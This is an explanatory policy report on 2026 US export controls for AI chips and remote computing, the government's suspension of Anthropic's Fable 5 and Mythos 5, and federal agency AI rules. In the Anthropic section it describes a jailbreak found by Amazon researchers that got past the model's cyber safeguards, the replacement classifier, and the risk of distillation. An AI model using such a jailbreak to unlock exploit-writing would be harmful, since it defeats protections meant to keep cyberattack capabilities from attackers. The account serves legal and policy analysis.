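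The interim final rule of November 19, 2026 narrows the gap by regulating the chips in the data center instead of the rental. It does not declare remote access to be an export, but a bill called the Remote Access Security Act would cover the access itself. The rule's data center control, in the new section 744.24 of the EAR, has a threshold of 12,000,000 aggregate TPP and is the one the Texas company had to check before its Malaysian sale. A customer counts toward the threshold if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The control covers data centers anywhere in the world, including those that American companies run.

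The knowledge standard applies at the time of the transaction, so a seller has to ask beforehand who the data center's customers are and who owns those customers. BIS expects chip exporters, foreign chip plants and data centers to carry out "robust due diligence." Section 744.24 does not bar an exporter from shipping if proper checks find no Chinese customers.

If the operator starts renting more than the threshold to Chinese companies a year after delivery, it then needs a license for the change of use, even if it bought the chips secondhand and had no part in the original export. It cannot rely on the usual exemption for foreign-made goods with a small share of American content, because under section 744.24 a covered American chip remains controlled after someone builds it into a foreign server.

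BIS counts "linked data centers" together to prevent operators from presenting one large cluster as several small ones. Linked data centers are sites that their operators have connected to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system.

Operators who file reports do not need a license for computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop. BIS reasons that running these systems does not pose the same threat to national security as training advanced models. But the same chips can do both, so the exemption depends heavily on honest reporting.

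Data centers that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from November 19, to get a license if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions." BIS did not threaten to penalize them for continuing. One possible reason is that the EAR can require a license only for exporting, reexporting or transferring, and an operator who just keeps serving an existing customer does none of these. BIS can still block that operator's next order of chips. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS made "contestable" statements about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal, which may matter if the government brings cases over those rentals.

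The rule's separate license requirement for chips going to Malaysia also covers Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS described the five as having a higher than normal risk of diversion, which means that goods end up somewhere other than the declared destination. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. American-owned buyers are exempt if the exporter files reports, which *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes as monthly. An American cloud company can therefore fill a data center in Malaysia with chips without a license, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. Both need a license under section 744.24 if they plan to rent more than the threshold to Chinese companies.

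### How many chips make 12 million TPP

An H100 has a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to pass the threshold of 12 million TPP.

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,800 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |

Most chips come eight to a server, so the threshold is about 95 servers of H100s or 42 servers of B200s. That is a small part of a modern AI data center but still a useful amount of computing power.

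The Chinese developer DeepSeek said in its December 2024 technical report that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using about 2.8 million chip-hours. The H800 has the same TPP as the H100, so that cluster had about 32 million TPP, or 2.7 times the new threshold. A company that rented 757 chips could in principle do the same training in about five months instead of two, so the rule would slow a repeat of V3 but not prevent it. Developers of newer frontier models use far more computing power, so the limit would constrain them much more.

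It is less clear how BIS will count customers. Wiley describes the threshold as computing power supplied to "an entity," while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies." If two unrelated Chinese firms each rented 400 H100s from one operator, their combined total of about 12.7 million TPP would exceed the limit, but neither firm would exceed it alone. A Chinese company might also rent from several unlinked operators and stay below the threshold at each. Training one model across such sites would be slow and awkward. Running a finished model for users would be much easier to divide, so the rule probably restricts training more effectively than everyday use.

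### Smuggling and Megaspeed

Nobody knows how many restricted chips reach China illegally. The best-known estimate for 2024 is between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. It comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organization. The range is wide because Grunewald and Fist had to infer the total from press reports and other indirect evidence.

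In July 2025, the Financial Times concluded from sales contracts, company filings and interviews that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. At $30,000 to $60,000 per chip, that is roughly 17,000 to 33,000 chips in a quarter. This method and the earlier one have different weaknesses, but both suggest that smugglers move at least tens of thousands of chips a year. If the median for 2024 is right, smugglers brought in about 70 percent as many chips that year as Kessler thought Huawei could make in 2025.

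Prosecutors have caught much less. On December 8, 2025, the day Trump announced the H200 sales, the Justice Department revealed that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a chip smuggling case. The network involved had used false paperwork to export or try to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. At $30,000 each, that is a little over 5,000 chips, under 4 percent of the median estimate for 2024. Enforcement looks weak by that measure, though the total would not include sealed cases or shipments that companies abandoned.

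The largest known investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company that US officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips on to China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive, helped broker $12 billion in deals between the company and Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. A headline that ran with The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* linked her to more than $7 billion in Nvidia chip sales to China. The two figures measure different things, and neither is a count of smuggled chips.

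The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation into Megaspeed's chip sales, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026). Malaysia's trade ministry is checking whether chips imported by Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, later left the country lawfully.

Sending restricted chips to China without a license has been illegal since October 2022, but renting out chips in Malaysia to Chinese customers was generally legal until November 2026. Until then, a company could buy billions of dollars' worth of chips, serve mostly Chinese customers and break no rule. Its order book would look much the same as a smuggler's, so inspectors would need to check whether the chips were in Malaysia to tell the difference. US officials have wanted Malaysia's help with this since at least March 2025, when its trade minister told reporters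 that Washington wanted to be sure that servers did not "suddenly move to another ship," according to Fortune (2025).

### The effect on Chinese developers

DeepSeek's V3 model is weak evidence that chip controls do not work, though the company's success is often cited as proof. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which were legal to export to China until October 2023. The model therefore reflects BIS's mistake in setting the 2022 threshold more than the effectiveness of the controls that followed. US officials have reportedly investigated whether DeepSeek obtained other Nvidia chips through Singapore.

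DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. He had no obvious reason to make American policy look effective. Chinese companies also pay smugglers' prices for chips and train their models in Malaysia, which suggests that Huawei can't supply enough good chips at home.

This shows that the controls have made work harder for Chinese developers, but not how far they have set them back. Researchers cannot observe how China would have developed AI without the controls, and the rules have changed almost every year. Scarcity also gave Chinese engineers a reason to use chips more efficiently, as DeepSeek did, and it gave Huawei a protected market. The size of the remote-access problem is uncertain. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) noted that BIS gave no estimate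 of it when announcing the November rule. Without a starting figure, it will be hard to tell in a year whether the rule has reduced the problem.

### Reactions to the November rule

Moolenaar welcomed the rule in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying that it closed loopholes China had exploited for years and that America's most advanced AI chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy." Trump's H200 policy fits awkwardly with that statement. A Chinese company can apply to import and own H200s, and officials no longer presume refusal, but in the same month BIS is restricting the company's rental of H200s abroad. The administration could reply that officials review both imports and rentals case by case, and that the H200 is no longer Nvidia's most advanced chip. But section 744.24 treats old and new chips above the control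 threshold alike, so the two policies reflect different views of which computing power is dangerous.

Governments in Southeast Asia have responded cautiously. Singapore said that it was discussing the rule's scope with US authorities and looking for ways to give legitimate companies trusted access to chips. Malaysia pointed out that it had required permits since July 2025 for high-performance American AI chips leaving or passing through the country. It could fairly ask why those permits were not enough, but the United States could cite the Megaspeed case, in which Malaysian officials are still trying to establish where some of the chips went.

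Their companies have tried to do business with both sides. Greg Poling of CSIS told CNA, a Singaporean broadcaster, that this would become "progressively harder" until they were "forced to make a decision." The rule does not force that decision yet, because a Singaporean operator can keep its Chinese customers if it stays below the threshold or gets a license. It may still find American customers simpler, because it won't have to explain them to BIS when it orders more chips.

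In the rule, BIS also warned governments that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that possible consequences include import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system. Those penalties would affect much more than data centers, and BIS has not said how much evasion a country would have to tolerate before facing them.

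## Export controls on AI models

In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export law for the first time to control access to a finished AI model. It told one developer, Anthropic, that the company needed a license before any foreigner could use its two newest models, even though customers abroad use closed models over the internet and never receive a copy of the weights. Egan (2026), a former legal adviser at the National Security Council and the State Department, called the controls "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Commerce withdrew the controls after 18 days, before any court had ruled on them.

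### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable was the public version, with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. A person close to the company said the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

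Researchers at Amazon then found a "jailbreak," a way of prompting a model that bypasses its safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and that Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both Sacks's account and Anthropic's.

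Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, later said that Anthropic was under export controls within two hours of refusing (Stan, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, 2026). The person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the administration had contacted the company on Friday, June 12, the same day Commerce sent its letter.

The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Until further notice, Anthropic needed a license to export, reexport or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located," as quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered transfers to its foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick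 threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

The control applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It therefore turned both models off for everyone that night, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

On June 14, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the restrictions. They argued that the restrictions could do more to help US adversaries, according to ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026). By then, Anthropic's technical staff were meeting officials almost every day.

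Lutnick eased the controls in a second letter on June 26. Anthropic could now give Mythos 5 to a list of trusted partners and their foreign employees without a license, and its own foreign employees could use it again. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that the list had over 100 US companies and federal agencies. Lutnick also wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for the two models, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He did not mention Fable.

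On June 30, Lutnick announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn" for both models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic confirmed this the same day and restored public access to Fable on July 1. It also promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for government research.

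### How serious was the flaw?

Sacks said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Another senior official blamed the company's "recklessness," according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reporting that the jailbreak opened up Fable's unrestricted cyber capabilities, including finding "zero-day" vulnerabilities (previously unknown software flaws) and writing working code to exploit them.

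Anthropic described something much smaller. On June 12 it said the technique was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and that the model had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Its later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), adds that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on less capable models. Several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and all of them, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

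The two sides may have been assessing different risks. Anthropic measured what Amazon's technique let an attacker do that other models did not already allow, while officials may have worried more about what the next technique would allow, because only the safeguards keep Fable's users from the full abilities of Mythos. Anthropic thought someone would likely find a "universal" jailbreak eventually, which would unlock a wide range of harmful behavior, although testers had found none in thousands of hours of searching. But this worry applies to any strong model with safeguards, and the Amazon report gave little new reason for it.

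Anthropic has the better evidence about the report. The company had an interest in the result, but other researchers who have the report could repeat the company's comparison. Lutnick gave no technical evidence in his letter.

The repair also suggests that the problem was limited. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said it blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases. The classifier also made Fable refuse more harmless requests during ordinary coding. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers thought highly of the old safeguards, which officials had considered too weak to leave in place.

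### The two authorities

One of the two legal authorities Lutnick cited was section 744.22 of the EAR (15 C.F.R. 744.22), which lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license because of an unacceptable risk of "military-intelligence" use. The section applies only to certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. According to the Harvard Law Review, Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the two models would serve.

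Mayer Brown thought that the models' reported abilities gave BIS some factual basis for finding such a risk, but it knew of no precedent for using that finding to require a license for every foreign person in the world. A Canadian law firm, for example, lost access to Fable because of what Chinese military intelligence might do with it. The government could answer that a Chinese agency can sign up through a front company in Canada, so a control limited to a few countries would be easy to evade. That is a fair point about online services, but accepting it would make the list of countries in section 744.22 almost meaningless for anything sold over the internet.

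The other authority was the interim controls provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), which seems to apply only to technologies that officials have already identified. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.

The letter could still be valid under section 744.22 even if a court rejected the use of section 4817. But section 744.22 requires an item subject to the EAR and an export, reexport or transfer of that item. The legal case therefore depends on what Commerce was controlling and whether it is exported, reexported or transferred when someone uses Fable.

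### Weights, outputs and access

Rozenshtein, who teaches law at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes three things that Commerce might have been trying to control.

| Object of control | What a foreign user receives | Fit with export law | Whom a valid control would affect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The weights | Nothing | Good | Mainly foreign employees who work with the weights |
| Particular outputs | A reply, such as exploit code | Possible for some replies | Users who obtain information tied to a controlled item |
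| Access to the running model | The ability to send prompts | Poor | Every foreign user |

Weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. BIS did not need to put Fable on the control list first, because section 744.22 covers any item subject to the EAR. BIS was not enforcing the one list entry for weights, ECCN 4E091. The exemption for published software seems unlikely to cover the weights, since Anthropic has never published them, though Harvard Law Review suggests that the exemption might protect Anthropic.

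A control on the weights would have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers who could fix the flaw, but not ordinary users, because the weights never leave the servers. Rozenshtein warned about the effect on these employees three days after the letter, and Lutnick's second letter partly solved the problem by letting them work with Mythos 5 again.

Export controls could apply to a model's outputs, because a foreign user receives the reply even when the model stays in the United States. "Technology" in export law includes information necessary for the development or use of a controlled item, and some software for cyberattacks is controlled. If Fable gave a foreign user instructions for building such software, that reply might be an export.

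Most replies contain no such information. Lutnick required a license for the models as a whole, and Mayer Brown points out that he did not identify any controlled item for which they were necessary. To defend a complete ban on this basis, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block the dangerous replies. That depends on the disputed facts of the jailbreak, on which Anthropic has the stronger evidence.

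The letter seems to have covered access to the running model, and controls on such access have the weakest legal support. They contradict BIS's view that cloud computing is outside the EAR, which it set out in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. All three were still on its website in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown. BIS can change its position, but companies had relied on it for years, and a confidential letter to one developer is a strange way to reverse it.

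Congress also seems to have thought that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lacked the power to regulate remote access. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would grant that power. The vote is only modest evidence, since legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt. BIS's later conduct may matter more. When it announced its November rule on remote computing, it described a control on chips and servers and did not mention models. If remote access were already an export, BIS could have regulated rentals of remote computing directly.

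### Is a reply a "release"?

If an Indian engineer on a work visa in California asks Fable to find a bug in her program, this is a deemed export only if it reveals technology or source code to her. She sees Fable's answer but not the model's weights, architecture or source code, and she could not work them out from it.

She could ask Fable something more dangerous later, but BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. Harvard Law Review therefore calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat her exchange with the model as a release. If the exchange was not a release, Commerce had no authority to restrict foreign users inside the United States.

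If the user moves back to Bangalore, the government no longer has to prove a release, only that Anthropic sent an item abroad. It still has to identify the item. If a cloud company copied the model's weights to a server in India, that would be an ordinary export. If the weights stay in Virginia, only the model's answer crosses the border, and the government has to argue either that the answer is itself controlled technology or that BIS's opinions on cloud computing were wrong.

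The government's best reply is that much of a model's value can leave the country through distillation, without anyone copying a file. In distillation, someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a second model on the answers, which gives the second model some of the first one's abilities. Anthropic cannot easily dismiss this argument, because it has often warned that DeepSeek and other foreign developers extract its models' capabilities this way.

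Harvard Law Review compares distilling a model to reconstructing a program's source code from its object code, which engineers can sometimes do, although it is slow and difficult. The deemed-export rule still excludes object code, so a company can let a foreign colleague in California run a program without a license even though he might try to take it apart. By the same logic, a model's answers should not each count as a release just because someone might use them to distill the model.

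Distilling a model is much like reverse engineering object code, but reverse engineering aims to recover the original program, while distillation produces a substitute, which may be enough for a rival developer. BIS could reasonably decide to treat models more strictly than object code, but it would have to write a rule saying so. Because distillation takes a great many questions, the risk of it justifies a limit on bulk use much better than a ban on a single question from an engineer in California.

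Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* gives a more practical defense of the government. Export controls have long covered software and intangible technology, and a frontier model is the kind of dual-use product they exist for. If a jailbreak might give foreigners dangerous capabilities, the cautious course is to stop the possible export first and argue about the technical merits later. This explains why officials would want to move fast, but not why using a model is an export, and BIS has power to stop only exports, reexports and transfers, however urgent the danger.

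### Questions from Congress

On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, which appear in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked for the technical evaluations behind the letter and the factual basis for finding a military-intelligence risk. They also asked whether other public models had the same capability, whether Commerce had completed the interagency and public comment process in section 4817, and, if not, on what basis it could bypass that process.

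According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee at a July hearing on his budget that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. He said the other departments that review license applications do not have to sign off on is-informed letters.

Kessler's explanation fits section 744.22, which lets BIS send a notice on its own, but it fits section 4817 poorly, because officials use the interagency process to identify technologies under that section. Unless they had already identified frontier models or their cyber capabilities, his testimony supports the argument that Commerce could not use its interim power against Anthropic.

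Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, asked about a Wall Street Journal report that Jassy had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler would not confirm or deny it. He said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, he said it was the job of another part of Commerce and named CAISI. His answer leaves unclear what CAISI had concluded by June 12, and whether its testers looked at the Amazon technique before Lutnick signed the letter or only after.

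The committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, objected that the administration increasingly made major policy through private letters to individual companies rather than public rules for all. Some Republicans were also uneasy, including Keith Self, who asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies instead of funding more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security," although he expected the government to develop more rules on the release of frontier models.

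BIS already has a way to write such a rule quickly. Mayer Brown suggests that it could define the technical features of concern and place models with those features in ECCN 0Y521, a temporary holding category on the control list. All developers would then know roughly which models were controlled before they released one. But a listing would not settle whether remote access is an export, so BIS would still need a new rule or law to control foreign users' access.

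### *Legion Legaltech v. United States*

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued in Washington on June 23 to challenge the letter. The startup makes litigation software and had a contract to use Fable 5, which it called "integral to building and operating its platform," according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and signaled that it would seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reported.

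Legion's main claim was that Commerce had exceeded its authority under ECRA. This is one of the few arguments still available under the exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act. Legion also argued that Fable and its outputs were "informational materials," which Congress excluded from section 4817. That argument overlaps with First Amendment arguments.

Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, so the court never ruled on the merits. Legion's lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process," as quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Anthropic had more at stake than any customer, but it was preparing to sell shares to the public and had good reason to settle with the government.

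### GPT-5.6 and later models

In the published accounts, the government limited the release of OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, through a request rather than a letter. OpenAI had shown officials the model's capabilities before the launch. On June 26, the day Lutnick partly released Mythos, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, about 20 according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer."

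Cybersecurity Dive reported that OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary but said it should not become "the long-term default." CAISI then tested the model, and the administration cleared it for a wider launch on July 7, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). OpenAI released it to the public on July 9 after a 13-day delay, compared with the 19 days that Anthropic's customers had lost access to Fable.

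OpenAI probably did not feel free to refuse. Tom's Hardware cites sources who said Lutnick called Altman to warn him against a public release before government agencies had approved it. The reported call came less than two weeks after Lutnick shut down OpenAI's main competitor. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) thought the question for the industry was now how voluntary pre-release review could be.

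Officials have since made the threat fairly explicit. When Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, he replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models." In October, Michael agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. A developer might well win in court, but its newest model could be offline for months before a judge ruled, while competitors kept selling theirs.

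Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public on September 1 and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Is-informed letters are normally confidential, so outsiders cannot rule out that other developers have received them.

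## How technical standards become binding inside federal agencies

Most of the legal doubts about controlling Anthropic's models don't apply when the executive governs its own use of AI, and Congress has passed several laws that call for rules on that use. Much of the technical content of those rules comes from NIST, which cannot make an agency follow its guidance.

A NIST document becomes binding on agencies when a statute, the President or OMB requires them to use it. In 2014, for example, NIST published its Cybersecurity Framework as voluntary advice for companies that run power grids, banks and other critical infrastructure. In 2017, President Trump required agencies to use it through Executive Order 13800, but it remained voluntary for companies. Once a document is binding, each agency writes its own policy and an official approves each system. The agency's inspector general, or the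 Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, may later check the results.

### NIST's AI framework and its security standards

NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, after Congress asked for a voluntary framework. It divides risk management into four functions: "govern" (who is responsible), "map" (where an organization will use a system and whom it may affect), "measure" (testing) and "manage" (what to do about the risks). It sets no minimum level of performance, so an organization could follow it carefully and still deploy a tool that is wrong a fifth of the time, if managers knew the error rate and accepted it.

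Under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA), federal agencies must follow the information security standards that NIST develops and the Commerce Secretary issues. Staff first rate a system as low, moderate or high according to the harm a breach would cause. They then select protections, such as access limits and activity logs, from a NIST catalog and test them. If the remaining risk is acceptable, a senior official signs an "authorization to operate." Each year, the inspector general or an outside auditor evaluates the agency's whole security program.

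These controls protect a system from intruders but do not show whether it makes good decisions. A tool that wrongly accuses applicants of fraud could pass every security test.

NIST has been adapting the catalog to AI. In August 2025 it proposed "overlays," which select and adjust existing controls for particular kinds of systems. The proposal covered generative AI, predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. (An agent is software that can act on its own, such as by running code or sending email.) In December 2025 NIST released a preliminary draft that applied the Cybersecurity Framework to AI, and in January 2026 CAISI asked the public how to secure agents. Drafts aren't binding, but a finished overlay would need fewer steps to become binding than the AI framework would, because agencies already have to use the catalog it modifies.

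### High-impact AI under M-25-21

The main rules on agencies' use of AI are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which OMB issued on April 3, 2025 as memorandum M-25-21. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum and is based on the AI in Government Act of 2020, which required OMB to issue such a memorandum.

OMB's memo M-25-21 requires agencies to follow a list of practices that OMB wrote itself. The practices overlap with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, but the memo never mentions the framework, and the practices bind agencies whatever NIST does. In the AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. Those edits would not by themselves change what an agency must do before it deploys an AI tool.

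The strictest duties apply only to "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects people's rights or safety, their access to services such as housing and credit, critical infrastructure, or sensitive government assets. A use can qualify even if a person makes the final decision. OMB presumes that 15 categories of use are high-impact, including medical diagnosis, crime forecasting, hiring and the detection of fraud in government services. An official who thinks a use in one of these categories is not high-impact must explain why in writing to the agency's Chief AI Officer, a post that every covered agency must fill.

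Agencies have to apply seven minimum practices to high-impact uses.

| Practice | What the agency must do |
| --- | --- |
| Testing before deployment | Test for expected real-world results and plan for the risks |
| Impact assessment | Record the purpose, benefits, data, costs and effects on privacy and civil rights; have someone outside the development team review it |
| Monitoring | Look for errors, security problems and legal violations after deployment |
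| Training | Teach operators to interpret the output and act on it |
| Human oversight | Make people accountable and, where practicable, add a fail-safe |
| Appeals | Offer timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate |

Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document these practices for existing high-impact uses. They must safely stop using any tool that does not comply. The rules do not cover AI in national security systems or most research, and intelligence agencies are exempt from the minimum practices.

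A Chief AI Officer can waive a required practice after finding in writing that it would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days and must confirm each year that the waiver is still valid. The agency must also publish a summary of the waiver. Some agencies have added their own limits. The National Archives, for example, allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances," according to the National Law Review.

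Every year, agencies other than the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets them report 20 everyday uses collectively, such as summarizing reports and generating code. They may withhold an entry for legal reasons but not to prevent embarrassment. Agencies must answer questions about testing, appeals and other safeguards only for high-impact uses that are fully deployed.

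OMB also states that M-25-21 creates no rights for the public. Someone who loses a benefit because of an untested tool may be able to sue under another law, but not simply because the agency ignored the memorandum.

### A benefits-screening tool from proposal to shutdown

Suppose a housing agency wants to buy software that scores applications for rental assistance and flags likely fraud. The program office first enters the tool in the inventory as "pre-deployment." Security staff rate the system, perhaps as moderate because it holds applicants' income records, and test its controls. A senior official signs the authorization to operate. This signature covers only security, and OMB treats accepting the AI's other risks as a separate decision.

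The program office then has to decide whether the tool is high-impact. Fraud detection is on OMB's list, but the office might argue that the score only tells caseworkers which files to open first. That argument is reasonable if caseworkers investigate each file from scratch, but much weaker if they freeze payments to everyone the tool flags.

If the Chief AI Officer rejects the argument, the agency can still run a pilot before completing all the minimum practices. The pilot must be limited in scale and duration, and the officer must certify it. When possible, applicants must be able to opt out.

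Suppose the pilot covers 20,000 applications, of which 200 are fraudulent. The tool flags 180 of those, along with 5 percent of the 19,800 honest applications, or 990. About 85 percent of the applications it flags (990 out of 1,170) are honest, although the vendor can truthfully advertise that the tool catches 90 percent of fraud.

OMB sets no maximum error rate, so the agency has to decide how to handle the tool's errors. It could require a caseworker to check every flag before delaying a payment, and give applicants a quick appeal. The impact assessment then goes to a reviewer who did not work on the tool. The accountable official reads the reviewer's comments and either signs to accept the risk or refuses. If the official signs, the agency updates its inventory entry and starts monitoring the tool.

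If monitoring later shows that the tool mistakenly flags elderly applicants far more often than others, the agency must stop using it until the problem is fixed, or permanently if no adequate fix exists.

In January 2026 the Small Business Administration (SBA) signed a $300,000 contract with the data company Palantir for a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the SBA left the pilot out of its AI inventory. Managers told the inspector general that the pilot was not high-impact, even though the model might flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed, and seems to be right that the pilot is presumed high-impact, since OMB explicitly names fraud detection. The managers could still have argued that the output was not a principal basis for any decision, but the SBA had no process for making that judgment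 and had not convened its AI governance board. The agency agreed to all six of the inspector general's recommendations.

### The Energy Department's laboratories

Contractors run most of DOE's national laboratories, so DOE's internal orders bind those contractors through their contracts, usually in an attached list of requirements. The department's cybersecurity order works this way, so a laboratory has to secure an AI system much as it would any other computer system. DOE has also published a reference guide on generative AI, but the guide is only advisory.

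It is less clear whether M-25-21 covers the laboratories. OMB uses a statutory definition of "agency" that excludes government-owned facilities run by contractors, including laboratories engaged in national defense research. But the memorandum covers AI used "on behalf of" an agency, which could include some of the laboratories' work. DOE lists laboratory tools in its inventory anyway.

Around the April 2026 deadline, DOE reclassified two Microsoft Copilot uses at Oak Ridge National Laboratory from high-impact to not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. These were its only deployed high-impact uses, and the change exempted them from the minimum practices. The change may have been a fair correction, because a general office assistant is rarely a principal basis for decisions about people's rights. DOE also waived independent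 review for a document search tool at Los Alamos, which did not need a waiver because DOE had classified it as not high-impact. The department did not respond to FedScoop's questions.

### Security directives under Executive Order 14409

In section 2 of Executive Order 14409, Trump told agencies to improve their defenses against advanced AI. The text in the Federal Register gives most of them 30 days.

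- The Committee on National Security Systems and the Defense Department were to prioritize the defense of their own systems.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, was to issue directives for civilian agencies. It was also to expand AI-enabled defensive tools and help agencies, states, rural hospitals and local utilities get access to security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.
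- OMB was to look for grant money for AI that detects software vulnerabilities.
- The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, had 60 days to expand a hiring program for cybersecurity specialists.

CISA has the strongest legal tool for this work. FISMA lets the Department of Homeland Security issue "binding operational directives," which civilian agencies must follow. On June 10, CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which requires agencies to fix software flaws on timelines based on risk (Smith, 2026, *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*). Agencies must use real-world risk rather than a standard severity score (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*). The directive fits Trump's instructions, but it came only eight days after the order, so CISA had presumably started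 work on it earlier.

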